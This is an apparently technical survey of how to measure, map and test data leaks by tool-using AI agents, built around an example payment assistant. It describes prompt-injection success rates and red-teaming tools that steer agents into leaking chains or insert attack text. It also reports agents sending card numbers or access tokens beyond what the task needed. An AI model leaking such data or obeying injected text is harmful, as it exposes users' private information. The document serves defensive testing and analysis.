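Much of the variation between runs doesn't matter. In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025) ran a calculator agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, five times on each of 50 inputs. On plain arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary between repetitions, although the standard deviation of the number of model calls was 45% of the average. A measure that counts every extra call would make this agent look unreliable even though its answers were stable.

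Mandl and colleagues propose comparing only the properties that later steps of a process depend on. They write π(*x*) for those properties of a result *x*, and call two results equivalent when the properties match:

*x* ≡ *y* if and only if π(*x*) = π(*y*)

One example is a programming agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment service. Two versions of the check with different code can be equivalent if they pass the same tests and use only approved libraries. A version that adds an unapproved library is not equivalent, even if it rejects the same account numbers.

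For data flow, π can be the set of all flows in a run, each written as a source, a field and a sink. Two runs are then the same if the same fields go from the same sources to the same sinks. The sink has to include the recipient as well as the tool, because an email to the auditor and an email to a stranger both use `send_email`. Applied to the payment example, this gives:

| Run | Fields from the payment record, and where they go | Tool similarity to run 1 | Same data flow as run 1? |
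|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date and amount to the auditor | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Date, amount, card number and security code to the auditor | 1 | No |
| 3 | Date and amount to the chat channel | 0.5 | No |
| 4 | Date and amount to the auditor; all four fields to a note | 0.67 | No |

A fifth run could read the file twice and send the auditor the right two fields in different words. Its tool similarity to run 1 would be 0.67, the same as run 4's, but its data flow would be identical to run 1's. Run 2 has a perfect similarity score but leaks the card number. Tool similarity therefore doesn't measure how often data ends up where it shouldn't. Neither Yagubyan nor Rabanser and colleagues counted runs by their data flows.

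Whether two runs count as equivalent depends on which flows the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves `save_note` off the list of sinks, run 4 becomes equivalent to run 1 and the later leak from the note goes unnoticed. Mandl and colleagues warn of this problem with an example in which nobody specified whether to accept account numbers in lower case, so two versions could pass every check and still treat the same customer differently.

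Equivalent runs aren't necessarily acceptable. Two runs that send the card number to the auditor have the same data flow, and both break the rules. Conversely, a run that sends the auditor only the date differs from run 1 and fails the task but leaks nothing. Mandl and colleagues also treat equivalence and acceptance as separate questions.

This definition covers only explicit flows. It would not show whether the amount influenced the choice of the chat channel in run 3.

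### What makes runs more alike

Lowering the temperature makes some agents vary less. In a small test of 20 questions with five runs each, Mehta compared temperatures 0.7 and zero. The average number of different routes per question fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, so at temperature zero both models took the same route every time they ran a question. GPT-5 went from 1.6 to 1.4 and Llama from 3.3 to 2.3. The software-repair agents' scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at higher settings, probably because their longer runs gave rounding differences more chances to change a token. Temperature zero also reduced DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one setup.

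A tester also has to check that the temperature setting works, because an agent can look more repeatable than it is if it doesn't. At temperature 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of Mehta's runs. The service sampled normally only after Mehta set top-p below 1.

Another approach is to give the agent fewer choices. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) and Gemma-3-27B (2025). The models calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified the clauses of a contract. Each task had four fixed steps. Dhage allowed only one tool at each step and forced the model to call it. The program checked the form of each tool's output and retried a limited number of times if the check failed. In another version, the model first had to write a plan in a fixed format, and no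 tool could run until the plan matched the permitted steps.

For each setup, Dhage counted how many of 100 runs exactly matched the most common trace:

| Task and model | No constraints | Forced tools and output checks | With a checked plan as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

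Dhage examined the traces and found that the tools and outputs of successful runs were already almost identical without constraints, although forcing the tools seemed to make both contract agents less repeatable. The wording of the plans varied, for example from "load_document" in one run to "Load Document" in another, but such a difference would not count under the data-flow definition.

With plan checking on, the program recorded a standard list of steps and tools in place of the model's own text, so the wording could no longer vary in the trace. Much of the jump to 100% in the last column therefore comes from this change in what the program recorded, and is weak evidence of how the agent acted. The paper's abstract gives 100% for all four cases, but its results give 98% for Qwen on the loan task, because the model failed to call the required tool in two runs.

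Runs with the full set of constraints used 15 to 17% fewer tokens than runs with none. Qwen finished 14 to 25% faster, while Gemma took 41 to 47% longer, possibly because it needed more attempts to write a valid plan. Dhage did not test tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent finds, which are the tasks where developers most need an agent that chooses its own tools.

Developers also fix plans in advance for security. In the payment example, a fixed plan of `read_file` followed by `send_email` would rule out runs 3 and 4, because the assistant could no longer post to the chat channel or save a note. It would still allow run 2, which follows the plan and puts the card number in the body of the email.

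## Mapping the possible flows before the agent runs

An analyst can work out from a conventional program's code alone every place a piece of data could go. The same method gives a correct answer for an agent, but one too broad to be of much use, and several research teams spent 2026 trying to narrow it.

### What static analysis needs

A static analyser needs a call graph, which records the functions that each function can call. It also needs a dataflow summary for each function, a rule for how the output depends on the inputs. In the five-line payment program, the call graph connects the program to `read_file` and `send_email`. The summary for joining two pieces of text is that the result carries the labels of both. When an analyser cannot inspect a function's code, someone has to write the summary by hand. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists tools that have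 such summaries for Android components and web requests, whose inputs and outputs have a fixed format.

An agent's code runs whatever tool the model names, so a call graph that includes every possible call needs an edge from the agent loop to every tool in the list. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AGENTFLOW* that static analysis cannot predict a single sequence of calls and must approximate all the runs that the program permits. The model call also has no dataflow summary because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the model can treat the same input differently in different prompts.

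### Counting the routes

The payment assistant has four tools. If it makes six calls and can pick any tool each time, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of tool names. With twenty tools there are 20⁶, or 64 million. These counts leave out the arguments, which can vary almost without limit.

The number of paths is less of a problem than it looks, because analysers can merge paths instead of following each one. They already do this for ordinary programs, where twelve independent if-statements also produce 4,096 paths (2¹²). For an agent, they only need to check which tool's output could end up in which tool's input. Four tools make 16 such pairs, and twenty make 400. The main difficulty is that a basic agent loop rules out none of these pairs, whereas an ordinary program's conditions and variables rule out many.

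### The safe answer

The safe rule is to treat everything the model writes as if it came from everything the model has read. The payment record has four fields and the assistant has three sinks, so the rule gives twelve possible flows:

| Fields | `send_email` (auditor) | `post_message` (chat channel) | `save_note` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, amount | Allowed | Forbidden | Could leak later |
| Card number, security code | Forbidden | Forbidden | Could leak later |

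The user asked for two of the twelve flows, and six others break the rules. The remaining four put a field into a note, and the field could reach the auditor or the chat channel from there in a later session.

This map is an over-approximation. It includes the flows in all four runs of the example and in every other run where the tools do only what their descriptions say. But the map is the same whether the assistant always sends the right two fields or leaks the card number every time.

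A deterministic copy of the assistant would have the same map, because the map is broad due to the model being opaque, not random.

### Adding the structure that developers declare

Wang and colleagues' analyser, AgentFlow, uses the way developers assemble agents to produce a narrower map of possible flows. In their example, a research agent has a web search tool and a stored memory, and it can hand its task to an operations agent, whose email tool always requires approval. No line of the program calls the email function directly, so an ordinary call graph could miss the route from a web page to an email.

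AgentFlow first looks for the constructs that developers use to declare agents, tools and handovers. It recognizes 143 of these, from five popular agent frameworks. It then matches each name in a tool list to the tool's definition. From this it records facts such as "the research agent may transfer to the operations agent" and "the operations agent may call the email tool, subject to approval". It combines these facts into a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and policies. The graph's edges show which parts belong together, where control can pass and where data can pass.

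An analyst can then query the graph for risky routes. The query returns every combination of a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* that meets three conditions:

- data can pass from *p* to *a*;
- control can pass from *a* to *c*;
- *a* can write the arguments of *c*.

For the payment assistant, this would return the route from the user's request to `send_email`. The graph also has an edge from each tool back to the agent for the tool's result, so a similar query could start from `read_file`. But the assistant is a single node, and any data that enters it can leave through any of its tools, so within one agent the graph rules out none of the twelve flows in the table.

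AgentFlow helps more when a developer divides the work between agents. If the agent that reads payment records has no email tool, hands nothing to other agents and shares no memory with them, the graph contains no route from a record to an email.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, at a median of 14 seconds each. It reported 4,357 routes from a prompt to a sensitive tool, in 238 projects. Tools that send data outside were the most common kind on these routes, appearing in 129 of the projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports against the source code and confirmed 73 of them. In 25 of the other 27, the route existed but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool, which could, for example, only read from a database. Confirming a report establishes that the code permits the route, but not how often a model would take it.

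The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported no risks, and found nine risks it had missed. Most involved custom code that AgentFlow did not recognise or tools that the program attached while running. These misses matter more than the false alarms to anyone who wants to rule flows out. AgentFlow over-approximates only the parts of a program that it can analyse, so a route missing from its graph could still exist.

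*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) adds detail about the code inside the tools. Suppose three tools can each run a shell command. One runs whatever the model wrote, another replaces it with a fixed command, and the third checks it against a list of permitted commands. A map that records only that a tool can run commands would treat all three alike. Cui ran an analyser on 67 projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations in 65 of them. There was evidence that input from the model or from outside could influence 41% of these operations. The rest aren't necessarily safe, because the analyser looks mainly at nearby code and can miss input that takes a longer route.

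### A rule for the model call

Xu and colleagues work on the other missing piece, the dataflow summary for a model call. They use the term placeholder for a value that a program inserts into a prompt, and they sort what happens to it into five levels. The examples here, which are invented, show what could happen to a card number:

| What survives | Example output |
|---|---|
| The exact text | The full card number |
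| The meaning, in other words | The digits spelled out as words |
| A compressed version | The last four digits |
| A single signal | "Card valid: yes" |
| Nothing | An email that doesn't mention the card |

These levels are divided into 24 finer labels, such as translation, summary and yes-or-no decision. The team started from 4,154 Python files that call language models. GPT-5.2 filled in each prompt with plausible values, produced an output, then labelled what happened to each of 9,083 placeholders. On a sample of 200, its labels agreed closely with those of two researchers. About 85% of all placeholders left some trace in the output, so the safe rule of assuming that every placeholder does is right most of the time.

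The team then tested whether the labels improve taint tracking. Reviewers examined 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as executing code or querying a database. They judged that an attacker's text could get from one to the other in 110 pairs. In the results, precision is the share of reported flows that were real, and recall is the share of real flows that the method reported:

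| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everything passes | 31.2% | 100% |
| Use the labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% |
| Ask a model to read the code and output, without labels | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| Use the labels, then ask a model to check the code | 98.0% | 87.3% |

The labels alone barely improved on the safe rule. They ruled out 41 pairs, two of which were real flows. Most of the gain in the last row came from the second step, in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the output of the model call could reach the dangerous operation, which is largely a question about ordinary code. The combined method missed 14 of the 110 real flows, while the safe rule missed none.

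The labels can also shorten a backward slice, which is the part of a program that could affect a chosen point in it. Xu and colleagues removed code that only fed placeholders with no effect on the output. This shortened the slices by an average of 1.3% across 295 files, and by an average of 15% in the 26 files with any such code. The overall gain is small because most placeholders carry content that the model uses.

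Each label in the study is based on one output, so it is unclear what the label means when the output varies. Suppose the payment assistant leaves the card number out of its email in 99 runs out of 100. A single sampled output would probably be labeled "ignored", and a tracker that relied on that label would stop following the card number in every run, including the one that leaks it. To be safe, the label would have to describe the most data that could reach the output in any run, which for free text is nearly always a full copy.

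Agents make this even harder. The programs in the study call a model at particular places in the code, each with its own prompt. An agent repeats one model call in a loop, with a longer context at each step, so one label would have to cover every decision the agent makes.

Restricting the output is more reliable than observing it. If the program accepts only "yes" or "no" from a model call, the answer can carry at most one bit of information about the payment record, whatever the model does. Repeated calls could still leak more, up to one bit per call.

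### Undecidability and risk

*SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), claims that predicting what an agent will do is equivalent to the halting problem, which "renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

The proof starts with the assumption that a perfect verifier can decide, for any agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can build an agent instructed to simulate *M* on *w* and to perform a forbidden deletion if and only if *M* stops. By deciding whether this agent is safe, the verifier would also decide whether *M* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect verifier can exist.

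The argument doesn't depend on randomness. It also applies to a perfectly repeatable agent and to ordinary programs, which people have analysed statically for decades despite the halting problem.

The theorem assumes an agent that can carry out any computation, with no limit on time or memory. Real agents have finite contexts and usually a maximum number of steps. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a time limit makes every such question decidable, but also that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, exact prediction is infeasible in practice, because an output of just 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possibilities.

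The theorem rules out a single verifier that is right about every agent, but an analyst may still be able to prove things about a particular agent and so limit the risk in advance. For example, if an agent has no tool that can delete files, it won't delete any, however its model behaves, and the analyst can check this without predicting the model's outputs.

Denning and Denning's compiler rejected some secure programs because of a trade-off that also applies to agents, as *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) points out for rules such as staying within a refund limit. The table of twelve flows involves the same trade-off but produces far more false alarms.

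Pérez-Acle uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to show how a gatekeeper can avoid having to decide whether any given program is safe. A program that searches for a counterexample, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one, is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. To classify this program correctly, a gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture. It can avoid this by refusing every program that contains the forbidden action, although it might then turn away a safe program. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

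A developer can also measure risk as a probability by estimating how often an agent leaks data on a given set of requests, even if it is undecidable whether any request could make the agent leak. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a related limit for filters on a model's output, and stress that it sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate.

Shi and colleagues are right on the narrower point that a fixed list of permissions can't allow an agent to read email for summarising meeting notes while preventing it from extracting password reset links. Preventing this requires checks while the agent runs, when the program has the actual data and tool calls.

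### What a static map can rule out

A static map is most useful for showing which flows are impossible. If the developer removes `post_message` from the payment assistant, four of the twelve flows disappear. If the developer also replaces `read_file` with a tool that returns only the date and amount, four flows remain, because each of those two fields can go to the auditor or into a note. The auditor is allowed to read both fields, so even a later email based on the note would break no rule. This holds at any temperature, for any model version and for any request, as long as no old note still contains a card number.

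*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) relies on the same idea. It models only the tool calls that the language model can produce, not the model's internal workings. Its main assumption is that the surrounding program can intercept every call before it takes effect.

Ruling out a flow in this way requires knowing what each tool can do. Removing `post_message` achieves little if the assistant also has a command line, which can send data almost anywhere. Even a web search tool that only reads sends the model's query to an outside server, so a card number in the query would leak. A tool can also do things that its description omits, like the weather tool that sends out credentials. An analyst can look for hidden behaviour in a tool's code if the source is available, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions work that summarises tools' effects in this way. Tools that the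 program adds during a run may be missing from the map.

Faults in the code around the model can also reopen a route. That code reads the model's output, picks the tool and checks permissions, and a permission check that runs after the action is too late to prevent it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote static analysis rules for such faults in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. They tested the rules on 217 publicly disclosed flaws that they had not used when writing the rules. The analyser CodeQL found 14% of these flaws with standard security rules and 75% with the new ones, though the new rules also raised many false alarms on current code.

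We can learn how often the flows left on the map occur only by running the agent. Lin and colleagues expect static modelling of an agent's data flows to fail, but they still start with a graph of which tools can pass data to which others, and use it to choose what to test.

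## What repeated test runs can show

A single run without a leak is weak evidence that the payment assistant won't leak data on the next run. If the assistant leaked the card number in one run out of 100, it would pass a single test 99% of the time.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the assistant leaks with probability *p* on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, a tester can rule out every value of *p* that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

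*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who use this rule will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 300 test runs without a leak, the assistant's leak rate could still be 1%. If it leaks once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester has about a three in four chance of seeing no leak in 300 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If customers ran the assistant 10,000 times a day, it would leak about ten times a day at that rate.

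Published tests that find no successful attacks have the same limits. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted it in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the attack success rate could still be 2.3%. The same article covers a more general test, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

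Repeated runs also can't show which of two models fails less often if neither fails during testing. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure, so a developer can't tell whether further training made failures rarer.

### When the bound fails

The 3/*n* bound depends on three assumptions that often fail: the tested model is the one in use, test requests come from the same mix as real ones, and the runs are independent.

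A model update sets *n* back to zero. If a team collects 1,000 clean runs on each of three versions of a model, only the last 1,000 apply to the current version, so the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

The choice of requests matters even when the model stays the same. Suppose two hypothetical assistants both leak in 0.1% of runs on average, but one has the same small chance of leaking on every request, while the other always leaks on one request in 1,000 and never on the rest. A tester who runs 300 different requests ten times each has a 95% chance of catching the first assistant's leak but only a 26% chance of catching the second's, because the second assistant does the same thing each time a request is repeated. Running 3,000 different requests once each would give a 95% chance in both cases.

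Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this variation between requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each request's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size, which let them forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

Such a forecast still depends on testing the right mix of requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a deliberate or accidental change in the mix can make failures much more common. If every test record keeps the card number in its own field, the tests won't show what happens when a customer types the number into the payment description.

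An attacker can choose the input and try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A leak with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt therefore has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have passed that rate by the eighth. The slower rise suggests that some test situations were much easier to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the absence of successful attacks in one setting doesn't show that another is safe.

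CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that testing repeated attempts may give more realistic results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, instead of choosing it after seeing a favourable result.

Runs also stop being independent when an agent keeps something from one run to the next, as the payment assistant does with `save_note`. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this can matter for a dangerous four-step task, where testers try each step ten times and the agent fails every time. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can say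 the same for only 10 attempts.

The delayed leak in run 4 is an example of progress kept between sessions. Once the card number is in a note, the agent has another chance to post it to the chat channel in every later session. A tester who clears the notes before each run would never see this leak.

### Finding rare leaks with fewer runs

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by using importance sampling. They run an altered model that leaks more often and, to correct for this, weight each leaking run by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 500 times as likely to produce a particular leaking run, that run counts as 1/500 of a leak.

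*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this method and describes its main weakness. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of leak that the real model does produce, the few examples get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. The method also needs the probability of each output, which some commercial models don't return.

Research on this problem is at an early stage. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling the original model until the behaviour appears and then training on those examples. This approach requires finding some real cases first.

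### Steering an agent towards a leak

Another way to save runs is to write requests that lead the agent to a risky combination of tools. AgentRaft, the system by Lin and colleagues, does this to find what they call data over-exposure. Let *D*(total) be everything the source returned, *D*(sent) what the agent passed to the sink, *D*(intended) what the user meant to send and *D*(needed) what the task required. The over-exposed data is then

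*D*(over-exposed) = (*D*(sent) \ (*D*(needed) ∪ *D*(intended))) ∩ *D*(total)

or everything from the source that the agent sent without the user wanting it or the task needing it. In run 2 of the payment example, this is the card number and the security code.

AgentRaft first builds a graph of the agent's tools. It links two tools if the output of one has a suitable type for the input of the other and a language model classifies the connection as plausible. It then lists every chain of tools in the graph that leads from a source to a sink without repeating a tool. For each chain, it writes five step-by-step requests for the agent to send only certain fields of an invented record. While the agent runs, AgentRaft labels the other fields and follows them through the trace. If any reach the sink, three language models vote on whether the task needed them.

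The researchers collected 6,675 tools from an online marketplace, but they used this collection to identify common types of agent and did not test every tool. The tests ran on four agents that they built themselves, with 121 functions between them and GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, making the choices. The headline percentages are shares of quite different totals:

| Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
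| 57% of chains over-exposed data | 347 of 608 chains, counting a chain if any of its five requests did so |
| 38% of requests over-exposed data | 1,158 of 3,035 requests |
| 65% of fields were over-exposed | 1,803 of the 2,756 fields sent in those 1,158 requests |
| 99% coverage after 150 requests | 93 of 94 chains in one of the four agents |

The 65% figure excludes every request in which AgentRaft found no problem, so the share among all transmitted fields must be lower. But some of the 261 chains in which it found no over-exposure may still leak, because five clean runs only rule out leak rates above 45%.

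The coverage figure comes from a comparison with random search. AgentRaft reached 69% of the 94 chains with 50 requests and 99% with 150, while requests written without the graph reached only about 20% after 300. This is strong evidence that the graph saves effort. But the 94 chains are the leaking chains that AgentRaft itself had found in that agent, so 99% coverage means that it found nearly all of them again. The total would not include a leak through a connection missing from its graph. Since 69% of 94 is about 65 chains, some of the first 50 requests must have counted towards more than one chain.

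Lin and colleagues found similar leaks in commercial products. For example, when a user asked the email assistant Shortwave to share a workspace ID with a colleague, Shortwave also sent access tokens from the same message.

### Reproducing a chain

ChainFuzzer, by Wu and colleagues, looks for routes by which an attacker's text could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It starts with tools whose code passes their input to such an operation and works backwards to tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a stored file. A language model then writes a request meant to make the agent follow each plausible chain of tools. If the agent departs from the chain, ChainFuzzer uses the trace of the run to find out why and revises the request, until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. It then inserts attack text and checks for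 a harmful effect.

ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains in 20 open-source agents with 998 tools, and generated requests that passed the five-run test for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Testing each tool alone would have missed the 302 vulnerabilities that involved more than one tool.

Wu and colleagues measured how reliably the agent followed a chosen chain by repeating requests for 200 chains ten times each:

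| | First request | Revised request |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that followed the chain | 27% | 95% |
| Requests that worked five times in a row | 9.5% | 92.5% |

A tester needs about ten attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a chain that runs 27% of the time, but only one for a chain that runs 95% of the time. Much of an agent's variation comes from requests that leave it room to choose, and a tester can remove that part by making those requests more explicit. Five successes in a row are still a fairly weak standard, since they only rule out success rates below 55%.

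Following the chain doesn't guarantee the harmful effect. On 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the effect occurred in 18% of attempts when ChainFuzzer repeated the same attack text and in 89% when it varied the text. Both figures exclude vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer never confirmed.

AgentRaft and ChainFuzzer steer the agent, so their percentages don't predict how often ordinary users will encounter a problem. A customer is unlikely to spell out a chain of tools step by step. Steered tests are better suited to showing that a flow is possible, which takes only one leaking run. Estimating how often the flow occurs requires a sample of real requests.

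### When the judge varies too

A simple program can check whether an email contains a particular card number, but deciding whether the auditor needed some other field takes judgement. Testers often leave that decision to a language model, so the measured leak rate then depends on that model as well as on the agent being tested.

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same evidence. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. The test was hard because the answers were close in quality, and some of the variation came from shuffling their order.

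In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran each comparison ten times with the order and model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%. Gemini's overall ranking of models barely moved because most of the changes cancelled out. They might not cancel out for a rare leak, where the result can depend on a single verdict.

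People don't always agree on what counts as a leak either. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues had 599 people assess messages written by agents, and two people agreed 78% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information. Narrower questions produce more agreement. In *MuPPET* (2026), a model judge agreed with a human 94 to 96% of the time on whether private information appeared in a text. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), they agreed 93 times out of 100 when only a complete and explicit disclosure counted. Testers will therefore get steadier results by listing the forbidden fields in advance than by asking a judge what the task needed.

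AgentRaft's panel consisted of GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers manually checked only requests that the panel had flagged. In those requests, 97.5% of the fields it flagged were over-exposed, and it flagged 98.3% of the over-exposed fields. The researchers could not discover requests in which the panel had missed every leak.

On one agent, the three models separately raised 32, 38 and 42 false alarms on 94 harmless fields, while the panel raised 4. Voting alone can't explain this improvement. With 112 false alarms across 94 fields, at least nine fields must have had false alarms from two or more models, and a majority vote would have repeated those errors. The panel must have differed from the single judges in some other way, perhaps in its instructions.

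Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models judging whether one sentence followed from another, φ was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. A panel of three with the same correlation would be worth 1.7. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Judgements about privacy may have a different correlation, but a unanimous panel can clearly be wrong.

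Even a good judge has trouble with rare leaks. If *p* is the true leak rate, *m* the share of leaks the judge misses and *f* the share of clean runs it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the assistant leaks in 0.1% of runs, and the judge misses 10% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs, it would flag about 109, of which only 9 would be leaks. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, or about eleven times the true rate. A person could remove the false alarms by reviewing the flagged runs, but the one missed leak would remain among the almost 9,900 runs marked clean.

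Missed leaks also raise the upper bound on the leak rate after a clean record, to about 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)). With a judge that misses 20% of leaks, the bound after 300 clean verdicts is 1.25% instead of 1%. If the misses are random, a tester can reduce them by judging each saved trace several times, without running the agent again. Repeating the judgement won't help with leaks the judge always overlooks, such as a card number spelled out in words.

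## Reconstructing where data went in a recorded run

Once the payment assistant has finished a run, its tool calls are fixed, even if another run might have made different ones. A full trace of run 2 contains the email to the auditor, with the card number in the body. From such a trace, an investigator can list the tools called, their order and their arguments without estimating any probabilities.

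The trace doesn't show where the words in a tool call's argument came from, even if the model is deterministic. If an email says "9,400", the model may have copied the figure from the payment record, the user's request or an old note. If the model wrote "just under ten thousand" instead, searching the email for "9,400" finds nothing.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on this problem and sorts the links in a trace by how they arise. The agent's program can log some links directly, such as `read_file` returning a particular record. A person or another model must infer others afterwards, such as whether the record influenced the email. The agent may also declare a link, for example by writing that it took the amount from the file, but this is weak evidence because a model can cite text it didn't use or fail to mention text it relied on.

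Finer logging doesn't help with the inferred links, because even a log of every token wouldn't show whether the email would have changed without the record. The survey therefore recommends that developers log whole steps and spend the rest of their budget on replaying runs and having people check links.

### What to record

To reconstruct a run, an investigator needs:

- the complete prompt, with the tool descriptions, since an argument could come from any part of it;
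- the exact model version and the settings that the program sent;
- every model output, including failed attempts and retries;
- the arguments and result of every tool call, in order;
- everything the agent wrote to memory or read back from it.

Real logs often omit or misstate details needed to reconstruct a run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes such problems in the logs of 2,957 runs on two synthetic financial tasks. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the program had never sent them a temperature setting. Where the agent's decision varied between runs, the program had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs. Khatchadourian could compare which tools the agents called, but not what data they passed.

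*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that captures what the agent's program sends to models and tools, instead of relying on a framework's logs. The recorder signs the finished record so that anyone can detect later changes. Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared. But a signature can't show that a record is complete. By default, if NovaFabric fails to capture something, it logs the error and the agent continues, so a signed record may have gaps.

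A full trace of the payment assistant also contains the card number and the security code, so keeping it for an audit creates another copy of the data the audit is meant to protect. The program could instead store only a hash of the card number, a fingerprint computed from its digits. An investigator could then recognise an exact copy of the number in an email, but not a reworded one.

### Re-running and replaying

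Re-running an agent means giving it the same request and letting the model and tools respond afresh, so the new run may take a different route. Replaying means restarting the agent's program and answering each model call and tool call with the recorded response, which reconstructs the old run.

Re-running an agent can give a misleading picture of the original run. In Khatchadourian's data, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled 50 data-quality problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only the first called the tool that escalates a case to a human. An investigator who re-ran that case to find out what the escalation contained could easily get a run with no escalation.

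*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of reproducing 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Starting again from the beginning reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts. The team's tool, SymTrace, replayed the recorded steps up to the failing one and let the system continue live from there, which reproduced the failure in 81%. Runs that had originally succeeded were no more stable, and 85 of their 162 re-runs failed.

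The replayed steps matched the record in every case, so the 81% does not measure the accuracy of the replay. The differences arose after live execution resumed. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it in the second because it had received too many. SymTrace's advantage over re-running was 10 percentage points in the 71% of cases with only two or three steps to replay, and 26 points in cases with at least nine. A model judged whether two failures were the same, so all these rates are approximate.

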